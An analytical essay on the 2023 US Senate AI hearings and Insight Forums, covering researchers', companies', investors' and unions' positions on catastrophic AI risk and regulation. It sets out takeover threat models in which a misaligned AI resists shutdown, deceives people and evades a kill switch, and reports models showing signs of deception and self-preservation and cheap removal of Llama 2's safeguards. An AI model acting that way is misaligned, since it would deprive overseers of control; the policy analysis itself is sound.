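With the differences set aside, the argument that Russell, Bengio, Bourgon and Tegmark made goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, and they may well succeed.
2. Nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the goals its designers intend, or how to check which goals it has.
3. A capable system with the wrong goal has reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and deceive people, because these things help with almost any goal.
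4. People can't count on stopping a system that plans and persuades better than they do.
5. The damage could be permanent and could include extinction, so there might be no chance to learn from the first failure.
6. Developers should therefore have to show that such a system is safe before they build or release it, and governments should be able to stop them if they can't.

Russell argued that companies would keep developing AI because of its potential economic value. He estimated that AI able to do everything people do would be worth about $14 quadrillion, based on raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, and compared this value to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer.

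The second premise had the best evidence in 2023. According to Bengio, removing the safety protections from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, cost only a few hundred dollars. The third premise had the least evidence, and Arnold wrote that current systems had not yet shown autonomous behavior of this kind. The reasoning is sound enough for a system that has a stable goal and plans far ahead, but someone could accept the other premises and still doubt that companies would end up with such a system.

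AI could cause a catastrophe without a machine takeover, because people can misuse a system that has no goals of its own. Russell described two experiments. In one, researchers changed the purpose of a drug-discovery system, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons. In the other, chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to MIT students, along with methods for making them and the names of DNA suppliers unlikely to check orders. Nobody made a weapon in either experiment, and a chatbot's instructions may not overcome the difficulties of laboratory work. But both results came from existing systems, and nobody could offer such results for a machine takeover.

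The four disagreed more than the list suggests:

| Speaker | Timing | Likelihood of disaster | Whether known methods can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Gave no date; expected that AGI would need several more breakthroughs | An unacceptable risk at current levels of safety | No, but researchers will eventually build provably safe AI |
| Bengio | Human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades | A distinct possibility | No; it needs a massive research effort, and AI to defend against rogue AI |
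| Bourgon | Hard to predict; cited researchers who thought it could be within ten years | Extinction is the most likely outcome if alignment is still unsolved | No; a solution may take generations |
| Tegmark | Gave no date | Mass casualties and extinction are real possibilities | Not for superintelligence, which nobody should build yet |

None of their statements gave a percentage for the probability of extinction, although Schumer would ask the eighth forum's guests for one. The disagreement about solutions probably matters most for policy. Rules that push companies to pay for the research might be enough if Russell was right that provably safe AI is achievable, but if alignment could take generations, as Bourgon said, those rules would fail and only a very long halt would work.

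The researchers and nonprofits have not softened their positions since the hearings. Bengio later told the Wall Street Journal that, without a change of course, major risks could be inevitable within five to ten years, and that people should feel the urgency in case it was only three, according to The Independent. In October 2025, he and Russell signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

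### What they asked Congress to do

Russell, Bengio, Bourgon and Tegmark all supported licensing in some form, along with a federal body to oversee advanced AI. Their other requests varied:

- Russell wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings. He asked for a kill switch that a company must use if its system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and for the compulsory recall of systems that break the rules. He also wanted an international coordinating body and more public money for safety research.
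- Bengio asked for independent audits, a regulator's off-switch, and registration of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He also proposed several secure nonprofit laboratories, under the joint oversight of democratic countries, to develop defenses against rogue AI.
- Bourgon asked Congress to make companies test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could halt a project in a national security emergency. He wanted a registry of advanced AI chips and tighter export controls. Ultimately he wanted an international coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it until scientists agreed that it was safe.
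- Tegmark asked for independent audits before release, security standards for developers, registration of large purchases of computing power, liability for harm, and money for safety research.
- Arnold, besides strict liability, wanted developers to have a duty to test for dangerous abilities and to fix or withdraw models that pose a continuing risk. Victims would be able to sue any responsible company for the full amount of the damage.

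Russell's own argument implies a problem with using a kill switch to stop a machine takeover. If a capable system would act to prevent interference, it would presumably act against the switch too. Russell's written version also covers copies of the system, but a company can't easily reach a copy running on a stranger's computer. The switch seems more useful against weaker systems that misbehave before they can hide it. Bengio claimed less for his off-switch, which would help if a developer was using AI to do harm, or wouldn't turn off a dangerous system because the system was too profitable.

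Russell had a more radical idea for stopping people who deliberately run dangerous software. Today's computers run nearly any program that isn't flagged as malicious. He wanted chips that would run a program only if it came with proof that it was safe. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so a criminal couldn't easily manufacture an alternative. Russell admitted that the change would be a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users.

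Russell's recall proposal is more practical and relies mainly on financial pressure. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build AGI, far more than any government could spend on safety. A company that had to withdraw its product until it could show that the fault would never recur might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to learn how its systems worked. Taken literally, the rule would have forced every product off the market, because Russell wanted it to cover defamation. His testimony described ChatGPT falsely accusing a law professor of sexual harassment and falsely reporting that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. He expected developers to reply that preventing this was too hard, which he told the subcommittee was "no excuse."

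*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) placed the burden of proof on developers in December and proposed a few "red lines", including self-replication, breaking into other computers and revealing classified information. Russell settled for these because nobody could yet write a rule that identified exactly the systems that threaten human survival. He acknowledged that a system could stay within every red line and still be dangerous.

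Bourgon had a similar worry about the October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report their safety tests. In a footnote to the official copy of his statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) objected that the order did not clearly require them to run any tests. Companies would then have a reason not to test, since they would have to report whatever they found.

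The sharpest conflict is between Bengio's proposed laboratories and Bourgon's proposed coalition. Bengio wanted several laboratories in different countries so that no single theft, accident or authoritarian takeover could leave democracy defenseless, and he suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. By December he was calling them "Frontier AI labs", and he expected that if one of their AGIs went rogue, the others could help defend humanity. The laboratories would therefore be building the kind of machine that Bourgon wanted every government to renounce. Bengio warned against starting an AI race in the name of preventing one, but he didn't explain how the laboratories would avoid doing so. The weakness of Bourgon's plan is that it depends on what he called "unprecedented feats of global coordination" and on nobody cheating.

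### Bengio's hundredfold estimate

At the July hearing Bengio offered a number for what regulation could achieve. Blumenthal had asked whether defenses against dangerous AI were within human reach. By his calculations, Bengio replied, the right regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100". If the chance would otherwise be 10 percent, for example, good regulation would bring it down to 0.1 percent. (The 10 percent is only an illustration, as Bengio gave no starting figure.)

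Bengio did not explain the calculations at the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, or in either of his written statements. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Russell. The total reduction would be about a hundredfold if rules on each of the four factors cut the risk to a little under a third of its previous level and the cuts multiplied. But Bengio didn't say he used this method, and nobody had measured any of the four cuts.

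The size of the estimate is also a problem. Bengio said in the same answer that regulation would not eliminate the risk, especially from bad actors who ignore the rules. If regulation had no effect on those people, a hundredfold reduction would be possible only if they accounted for less than 1 percent of the original risk. If they accounted for 5 percent, even perfect compliance by everyone else would reduce the total only twentyfold. Regulation could do better if it also kept powerful models out of their hands, which was the purpose of Bengio's rules on access. Bengio qualified the figure of 100 with "maybe", and that qualification deserves more weight than the figure itself, which is best read as a well-placed expert's strong opinion that regulation would help a great deal.

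### Where they placed present harms

Russell wrote the most about present harms. His July testimony had pages on biased algorithms, manipulation, disinformation and lost jobs, and the first item in his program was "urgent regulation to address current problems." By December he had cut this to a short summary and a disclaimer that he did not mean to imply existing harms should be neglected. He referred senators to his earlier testimony for the remedies.

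Bengio tied discrimination and extinction risk together more closely than anyone else. He argued that when a company unintentionally builds a face-recognition system that works worst on Black people, it has already failed at alignment, because the system doesn't do what its designers meant it to. A rogue superhuman AI would be the same kind of failure with far more power behind it. In theory, this is a good reply to people who think the extinction warning distracts from discrimination, but the remedies overlap less. Independent audits might catch a biased lending algorithm, but a registry of systems trained with enormous computing power would not, because a bank can use a very small model to wrongly refuse someone a loan.

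Tegmark cited social media's damage to mental health and public debate as a cautionary tale. His institute was more explicit in July, when Aguirre named discrimination and disinformation as harms that advanced AI could make worse. Arnold's liability proposals would apply to harms of any size. Bourgon gave present harms a single paragraph, about his wife, whose business selling digital design assets looked likely to collapse as AI image generators improved. He used the story to show how quickly the technology was moving and proposed nothing for people in her position.

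## Technology companies and investors, divided over the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies building the technology, supported the researchers' warnings. Both told senators that future AI systems could help someone kill large numbers of people and that developers should measure this danger as it grew. Investors were more hostile to the warnings. At the eighth forum, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of the investment firm AI Fund said the extinction warnings lacked evidence and that rules based on them would hurt startups and open-source software.

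### Amodei's three kinds of risk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began his July testimony by addressing a question he expected everyone to ask, which was why anyone should develop AI if the risks were so severe. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) argued that AI could speed up cancer treatments and lower the cost of energy, and that adversaries would have it to themselves if the United States gave it up. He also argued that the best defenses against powerful AI often need powerful AI, so a company that wants to develop those defenses should work at the frontier.

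Any laboratory could give the second and third answers, and if they all did, they would race one another while each believed it was being responsible. Anthropic saw at least part of this problem. In the company's submission to the eighth forum, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) called it a "difficult trade-off". Safety research on the largest models might hasten the release of dangerous technology, but researchers who stayed far behind the frontier might never encounter the most important problems.

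Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them:

- Short-term risks were already present or about to be. They included biased or false answers, propaganda, and violations of privacy and copyright.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for someone to use it for large-scale destruction, above all with biology.
- Long-term risks would come with systems that act on their own. At the extreme, such a system might threaten humanity as a whole.

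He wanted the subcommittee to concentrate on medium-term risks. He had signed the May statement on extinction and called the long-term risks "at least potentially real", but he thought they were too abstract to make policy about directly, and that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice for them. As a result, the company executive gave loss of control less attention than the other two witnesses did on July 25.

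Amodei looked a few years ahead partly because the power of AI systems was growing so quickly. He measured that power, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every year or two, and efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates imply that power was growing between sixfold and twentyfold a year. It would be about 30 times greater after two years at the slow end, and 8,000 times greater after three years at the fast end. These figures measure what goes into a system and can't be used to predict when a chatbot will be able to help with a biological attack, so Amodei's case depended heavily on a study that Anthropic had just finished.

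### The biology study

Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether large language models could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and Amodei told senators that this was one of the things keeping the public safe. The researchers found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that systems two or three years later might well fill in all of them, which would let many more people carry out a large-scale attack.

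The finding is modest and believable, but the forecast also assumes that missing knowledge is the main obstacle, which Ng disputed in December. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, pointed out that anyone can get advice from ChatGPT on how to win an Olympic medal (find a good coach, pick the right sport, train hard), but winning one remains difficult. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI, because of the laboratory work. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies, which have far more money and skill than a terrorist group, would presumably start producing numerous cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could produce plagues.

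Ng was right to separate advice from laboratory skill, and Amodei didn't say how much of the difficulty lay in each. The early warning is less reliable, because a cure has to be shown to work in patients without harming them, which takes years, and a weapon doesn't have to pass that test.

Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail". Publishing the method would have been reckless, but without it outsiders couldn't tell how many steps the models had filled in, or whether a determined person using a library would have done as well. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that the government officials he had briefed all found the results disquieting. Their reaction is some corroboration, although the account of it comes from Amodei.

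Anthropic responded to its findings by training its chatbot, Claude, to refuse more requests for dangerous information and by building systems to catch users who broke its rules. It also began sharing findings like these with other laboratories. Amodei doubted that voluntary measures would be enough, because a bad actor could build a model from scratch, steal one, or adapt a powerful enough open-source model if one became available.

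### His three requests

Amodei asked Congress for three things:

- Secure the supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the chips themselves and the finished models. Companies like his own would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal a model.
- Test and audit new models, both at checkpoints during training and before release. Biological, cyber and radiological misuse would come first, but the tests could also cover bias, privacy and a system's ability to escape control. A model that failed would stay off the market.
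- Fund the science of measurement, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed national pool of computing power for researchers.

He thought the three supported each other. Controlling the supply chain would give the United States enough of a lead to be strict with its own companies, and better measurement would make those strict rules meaningful. Without measurement, he told Blumenthal, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

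Amodei acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to run reliable tests, so the second request depended on the third. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he expected a dangerous system to pass its tests at least once and perhaps repeatedly, so he also wanted a way to recall systems after release. When Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei said that world experts had been key in biology but that other subjects might need something else. He was more concerned that regulators be able to replace a test once they learned it was bad, as aviation regulators had to do in the early years of flight.

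Amodei also wrote in his testimony that because AI systems are so hard to control, rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He left this out of his opening speech. He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to deploy such systems safely.

Hawley was most interested in the supply chain and asked whether the United States should restrict or ban Chinese components. Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about American technology ending up in the wrong places. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI, since so many advanced chips pass through factories there. Amodei agreed that this was a serious weakness. He thought moving production would take five to seven years, and he expected the dangerous applications to arrive sooner than that.

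### Company policies that tie safeguards to tests

By December Anthropic had a company policy on testing its AI models, and OpenAI was writing one. Both companies planned to test for particular dangerous abilities and to tighten their precautions as those abilities grew.

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. Kaplan explained that it drew on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories. Each AI Safety Level requires security and safety measures that match a model's potential for catastrophe, and higher levels require stronger proof that the model is safe. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, the policy would "implicitly" require Anthropic to pause training more powerful ones. During a pause, the company could keep using its existing models, including to develop the missing safeguards, and would have a commercial reason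 to finish them.

*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) described OpenAI's forthcoming Preparedness Framework. Mądry's team would track four dangers: personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously. It would also forecast their growth and look for dangers nobody had yet thought of. Reaching certain thresholds would trigger changes in how the company secured, developed and released its models. Mądry did not say where the thresholds lay or whether crossing one could stop a training run, so Kaplan's commitment was more definite.

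The companies also differed over releasing AI systems. Mądry credited much of OpenAI's understanding of safety to "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually more powerful systems and learning from how people misuse them. Amodei had told senators in July that broad release was often the only way to discover bad behavior, but also that it "is what creates the risk". Learning from misuse is a sensible way to deal with fraud but would be a terrible way to deal with engineered plagues, because the first case could itself be catastrophic.

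Under both policies, a company would set its own thresholds, run its own tests and decide whether it had passed. Kaplan offered Anthropic's policy as a prototype for later regulation, while Mądry requested nothing from Congress in his statement. Neither man tried to raise alarm about existing products. Kaplan wrote twice that 2023's systems posed no imminent concern, and he conceded that almost everyone who had thought they were working on one of history's biggest developments had been wrong.

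### Whether there was any evidence

In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) complained of a "loud chorus" of people who predicted the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". He argued that they would cause panic and bad regulation, and would distract from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and consumer data protection.

Casado's own statement contains very little data, and one of its factual claims is badly wrong. Critics often called AI models black boxes because nobody could explain how they reached their conclusions, and Casado wrote that recent advances had "now solved this problem". At the same forum, Kaplan described reverse-engineering a model as "a very difficult problem" on which Anthropic had made some progress, such as working out how models memorize and copy text. The error matters because failing to find a dangerous goal in a model is not very reassuring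 if researchers can't inspect its goals.

Ng engaged more closely with the warning. He had spoken to many of the people who were worried about extinction and still saw no plausible way for AI to cause it. Most of their arguments, he wrote, came down to "it could happen", and he could no more disprove that than he could prove that Earth's radio signals won't lead aliens here to wipe everyone out. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the chance of disasters they can picture. To do better, he suggested breaking each scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. His example covered a takeover by AI within the next hundred years:

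1. A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 1 in 1,000.
2. No other leading AI system notices and helps to stop it. Less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people who control nuclear weapons. Less than 1 in 100.

The result is 1 in 10 million. Ng said the calculation was only an illustration and that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the true risk was "vanishingly small".

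The method is good because it forces people to say which step they disagree about, but the numbers are weak. Multiplying the figures works only if each is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a leading system had gone rogue, its rivals might have the same fault, since they probably learned from similar data by similar methods, and a system clever enough to be dangerous might hide what it was doing. If steps two and three each had an even chance, the total would be 1 in 4,000, with Ng's first figure unchanged. That first figure is also doubtful. Ng defended it by saying that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but Bengio's skilled contractor also knew what the client wanted and still exploited the loophole.

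Russell's reply was about the burden of proof. He told Miller that people were entitled to be skeptical of the risk if they already knew how to control such machines, but nobody in the room had raised a hand to say they did. This is a good reason not to build them yet, but it isn't evidence of how likely a disaster is, which Ng had asked for.

The best evidence on the warning side was the rate of improvement. Bengio reminded the forum that in 2019 the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. Kaplan added that language models had already surprised researchers by showing signs of deception and self-preservation, though he thought these probably came from their training text. A trend in ability is weak evidence about what goals a future system will have. Kaplan proposed to study that directly by training deception into models too small to do any damage and measuring how the tendency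 changed with size. Such experiments could supply the data that Casado found missing, and researchers would not have to wait for an accident to get it.

### Earlier panics

People have often been wrong about new technology, and Ng directed senators to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects examples. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, compared fears of "God-like AI", a phrase popularized by the investor Ian Hogarth, with fears about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN in Switzerland. Newspapers had speculated that the particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It instead led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, and CERN was still answering questions about black holes on its website in 2023.

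Omaar thought that religious language made both debates worse, because it suggested that scientists were guilty of hubris before anyone had looked at the facts. But she didn't conclude that the risk was imaginary. Since experts disagreed and policymakers had no way of knowing who was right, she thought policymakers would have to "contend with the potential risks", a position quite different from Casado's.

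The collider is a weaker precedent than it looks, because physicists had a well-tested theory of particle collisions with which to reassure the public. Omaar observed that research on AI safety was "still nascent", and used this to argue against an expert panel like the one on climate change, which she feared would produce only a brittle consensus. But the immaturity of the research also makes the danger harder to dismiss. Bourgon's objection to the old policy playbook also applies, because if general AI really is different, the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide. Past false alarms are a fair reason to demand evidence, but no record of past warnings could include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it.

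Omaar proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, watch for signs that someone had built it, and plan whom to tell. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. The institute would be cheap, and people who disagree completely about the danger could support it. But if Bourgon was right, detecting AGI once it exists would be too late. The company most worth watching could also decline to join.

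### Lost benefits and the case for regulating uses

Ng wanted the government to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car or a machine in a weapons laboratory. Governments regulate cars and weapons, but he thought it would be silly to regulate motors by horsepower. He objected equally to judging a model by the amount of computation used to train it, as President Biden's executive order had done that October, since a small model can also give bad medical advice or spread disinformation. IBM had taken a similar position at the May hearing, where Altman asked for licensing.

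Ng still wanted a fair amount of regulation, including rules to keep medical devices safe and prevent lending software from discriminating. He thought the rules should get stricter as a product reaches more people, so that a company with 100 million users would have to disclose much more than a project testing on 100. He also wanted Congress to fund NIST and other agencies to estimate the probability of catastrophic risks, which is close to Amodei's third request.

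Surman disagreed with Ng about where to regulate, although he was one of the firmest defenders of open-source AI. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement for the Mozilla Foundation, Surman (2023) told senators to be skeptical of anyone who wanted to regulate only the final product. Some faults, such as prejudice and a tendency to invent facts, get into a model during its original training, and a company that later builds on the model may be unable to remove them. The number of users is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. It works for disinformation, which does more damage the further it spreads, but a single user could be enough to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen.

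Caution also has drawbacks. Ng had heard of students who avoided AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. He argued that alarm was using up the limited time that Congress and the White House had for AI, and that any estimate of the risk should subtract the disasters that AI might prevent, such as pandemics. Russell answered this sort of argument in July by denying that safety and innovation conflict, because an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". He dismissed the conflict too quickly, since Amodei had just told the same senators in writing that safety standards might slow the whole field, and patients would then wait longer for treatments. The better reply is that delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction is permanent. How much delay is worth accepting then depends on the probability of extinction, which leads back to Ng's three numbers.

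Casado feared that "overbearing regulations" would give leadership in AI to China, whose government uses the technology for surveillance and control. Amodei wanted an American lead too, but he listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way to lose it. Casado didn't explain how publishing American models would help preserve that lead when Chinese laboratories can download them too.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Casado's firm, went furthest in arguing that regulation would sacrifice AI's benefits. In June he published an essay of nearly 7,000 words in which he called fears of catastrophe misplaced and favored open markets over regulation, according to a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a summary of a podcast about the essay. In October he published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that, as Miller read it, appeared to equate regulating AI with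 murder. The reasoning is that if AI will save lives, anyone who delays it causes deaths. By the same reasoning, anyone who rushes a dangerous system into use is responsible for the deaths it causes, so the argument works only for someone who already believes AI is safe.

A week after the manifesto, Andreessen and Max Tegmark both attended the second forum. Guests told VentureBeat that the clash between the two extremes did not dominate the forum. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not feel completely insurmountable.

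Andreessen Horowitz later had more success with this position. In March 2024 Senator Young, one of the four forum hosts, discussed the forums with Casado at the firm's summit (Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*). Later that year Casado was among the most forceful opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for large models, and Fortune (2024) described his campaign as a winning one. He has continued to argue that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development.

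### Whether open models are safer

Surman and Casado both defended open-source models at the forums, as did the image-generator company Stability AI in a letter to the May hearing. They argued that thousands of outsiders can look for flaws in a published model, whereas customers of a closed model have to trust the company that made it. Stability AI (2023) added that a bank or hospital could adapt an open model without sharing confidential data, and that small firms could build products without depending on a few suppliers. Chief executive Emad Mostaque, who wrote the letter, said that his company was not on "a quest for godlike intelligence". He had also signed the March call for a pause, so not every supporter of open models dismissed the danger.

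Surman gave the example of researchers who had used open models to develop a method for testing chatbots' safety filters. The method also exposed a weakness in closed commercial products. Mozilla's joint statement on openness, which more than 1,700 people signed, called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. Surman told Miller that AI might well pose future security risks but that tying them to open source was a "red herring".

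Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already taken the opposite side. Meta had offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within days the full model was online. In June, the senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened the open-source community.

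Blumenthal returned to the subject at the end of the July hearing, saying that people had modified Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Stability AI's license forbade exploitative uses, but it can't stop someone who has the model on a private computer and ignores the license.

Bengio, who answered first, had been a "staunch advocate" of open source for his whole career and thought that only a tiny minority of published code was dangerous. For that minority, he repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if nuclear bombs were software. He wanted governments to define which systems were dangerous and keep updating the definition. He also wanted universities to review AI research as they review biology experiments, because a rich bad actor could use a harmless academic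 program to train something much larger.

Amodei had no objection to small and medium-sized open models and thought that the risks of those already released were "relatively limited", but he worried about where the trend would lead in two or three years. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off an abuser and change what the model will do. Once the model is public, he said, all of that is "entirely out of your hands". He suggested that senators challenge the advocates of open release to find safeguards that users couldn't easily remove.

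Nobody at the forums is on record as meeting that challenge, which points to a weakness in Casado's comparison with ordinary software. When a volunteer finds a bug in an open-source program, the developers fix it, and everyone who installs the new version is safer. Ng relied on the same process when he argued that exposing vulnerabilities favors the defender, though he admitted that a regional bank might struggle against a hostile government with better AI. But a published model may be dangerous because of what it can do for its user. A terrorist who has a model that helps with pathogens won't install the version that refuses. Volunteers also can't read a model the way they read code.

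Openness therefore makes a model's faults easier to find but harder to correct. For the models of 2023, the advantage was probably larger than the disadvantage, and even Amodei came close to saying so. Surman also warned that big companies were using talk of openness as a "facade", and suggested that the law treat a small nonprofit differently from a large company that gives models away as a business strategy. Amodei similarly distinguished small developers from corporations that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

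In a later podcast, a16z argued that uncertainty about regulation was pushing American developers toward Chinese open models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters at the Capitol in 2026 that open source was an "important part of the ecosystem" and that he was open to mandatory testing before release.

### Who stood to gain

Both sides accused each other of arguing for their own financial interests. Ng wrote that large companies were playing up fear to win licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that nonprofits invented dangers to raise money to fight them, and that individuals earned speaking fees from alarm. He acknowledged that some people were sincerely worried. Casado predicted that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit any licensing system. Surman thought that some companies were already pushing for rules that would lock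 in their position, and linked to Altman's May testimony.

Omaar told Miller that guests at the eighth forum had debated whether the alarm came from genuine fear or from motives such as regulatory capture, and attendees said that the guests quickly dismissed the capture theory. They can't have been unanimous, because Casado and Ng had both put the theory in their written statements. Miller also treats two claims as one: that regulation would stifle innovation, and that companies like OpenAI wanted it in order to keep out competitors. The report is decent evidence that most guests didn't believe the warnings were a ploy, but Miller didn't name the attendees who described the debate or say which arguments had persuaded the guests.

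Russell made the opposite accusation, telling Miller that the guests who said their p(doom) was zero were "almost perfectly" the people with a financial interest, who worked for AI companies or invested in them. No list of the answers exists, so nobody can check this. Even if he remembered correctly, the guests' views could have led to their financial interest, since people who think AI is harmless are more likely to invest in it, just as people who fear it are more likely to join a safety nonprofit. Anthropic and OpenAI also complicate the pattern, because they had more money at stake than almost anyone and still sent people to discuss catastrophe.

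In July, Hawley had asked Amodei about Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent. Amodei said that this sounded broadly right and guessed that the stake was in the low double digits. He said that Google had no control over board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud services. Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said that this wasn't happening at present and that he couldn't speak to the future. When Amodei explained that Anthropic trained Claude to avoid misinformation, Hawley asked whether it also told Claude not to help massive companies make a profit.

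Hawley was worried that a handful of companies would control the technology, whatever they said about ethics. He wasn't accusing Amodei of inventing the danger. The size of Google's stake is relevant to who controls the technology, but not to whether a chatbot can help make a weapon. Blumenthal had a similar worry, that agencies often become "captive" of the industries they regulate. He concluded that citizens should also be able to sue AI companies, but he didn't argue against having an agency.

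Some of Amodei's requests fit Anthropic's interests. A company that already tests its models has less to fear from compulsory tests, and limits on open release would hurt a competitor like Meta. Other requests would have burdened Anthropic, including the cybersecurity rules and a possible field-wide slowdown. Its conduct is also some evidence of its motives. On the morning of the hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) noted that AI companies asked for regulation while moving at "breakneck speed", but that Anthropic had been slower than OpenAI to release products. The people who rejected the warning had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz and AI Fund invested in the kind of companies that licensing might hinder, Stability AI's business was built on open models, and Mozilla was setting up an AI laboratory.

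A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it, and an investor can be right for selfish reasons, but motives should affect how far people trust a claim that nobody else can check. Anyone can redo Ng's multiplication with different numbers, so his investments hardly matter. The public had only Anthropic's word for the result of its biology study, so the sensible response was to have people with no stake in the company repeat it. Amodei asked for something close to this when he said that governments and other outside experts should lead such testing.

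## What labor and civil-rights participants asked for

Union leaders and civil-rights lawyers mostly told the forums about harm that AI was already doing to the people they represented. They asked for the right to bargain over AI at work, for tests before and after a system goes into use, and for laws that victims could enforce. Several never mentioned extinction. Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, told senators not to let doomsday scenarios distract them. Okezue Bell, president of the civil-society group Fidutam, thought Congress could deal with present and future dangers together.

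### What the unions wanted

Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, spoke at the first forum. She recounted her remarks that December in a speech for a Harvard conference, *AFL-CIO President Shuler’s Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (Shuler, 2023). She said she had urged the technology executives to "Bring workers in early in the process", while they were still developing a product, and to retrain people who needed new roles. In the Harvard speech she added that AI affected civil rights, relationships and people's ability to finance a home, but she did not mention extinction.

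Shuler also brought the forum a report from Ed Stackhouse, who helped train, test and evaluate Google's search and AI systems. According to NABET-CWA's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*, Stackhouse was concerned that Google's working conditions affected the quality and reliability of its AI-generated search results. His concern is relevant to AI testing more broadly, since companies rely on workers like him to do some of it.

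Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), represented the union at the workforce forum, but its secretary-treasurer, Salaam, wrote the statement, *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. The statement described a survey of nearly 3,000 of the union's call-center members, conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities. Many worked with software that monitors calls, assesses the agent's tone and pace, offers prompts and alerts managers. Most respondents said this automated feedback made their jobs more stressful. Workers of color reported that systems supposed to measure empathy were biased against them, and some agents risked discipline for following a prompt that broke company policy.

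The survey measured union members' opinions of the tools, so it can't show how well the tools worked. But it also found that tools for looking up product and customer information improved job satisfaction, which makes the complaints about surveillance more believable.

Salaam asked Congress to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, which would require employers to negotiate over it in good faith with their workers' unions. She also asked for a ban on abusive surveillance, limits on data collection, help for people whose jobs disappear, and a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human. CWA contracts already limited how often managers could monitor calls and guaranteed workers some time between calls.

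Most American workers have no union and gain little from bargaining rights, so Salaam also wanted heavier penalties for employers who break labor law. She gave the example of the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after their union election became official. The association soon had to shut down the chatbot because it gave inappropriate answers.

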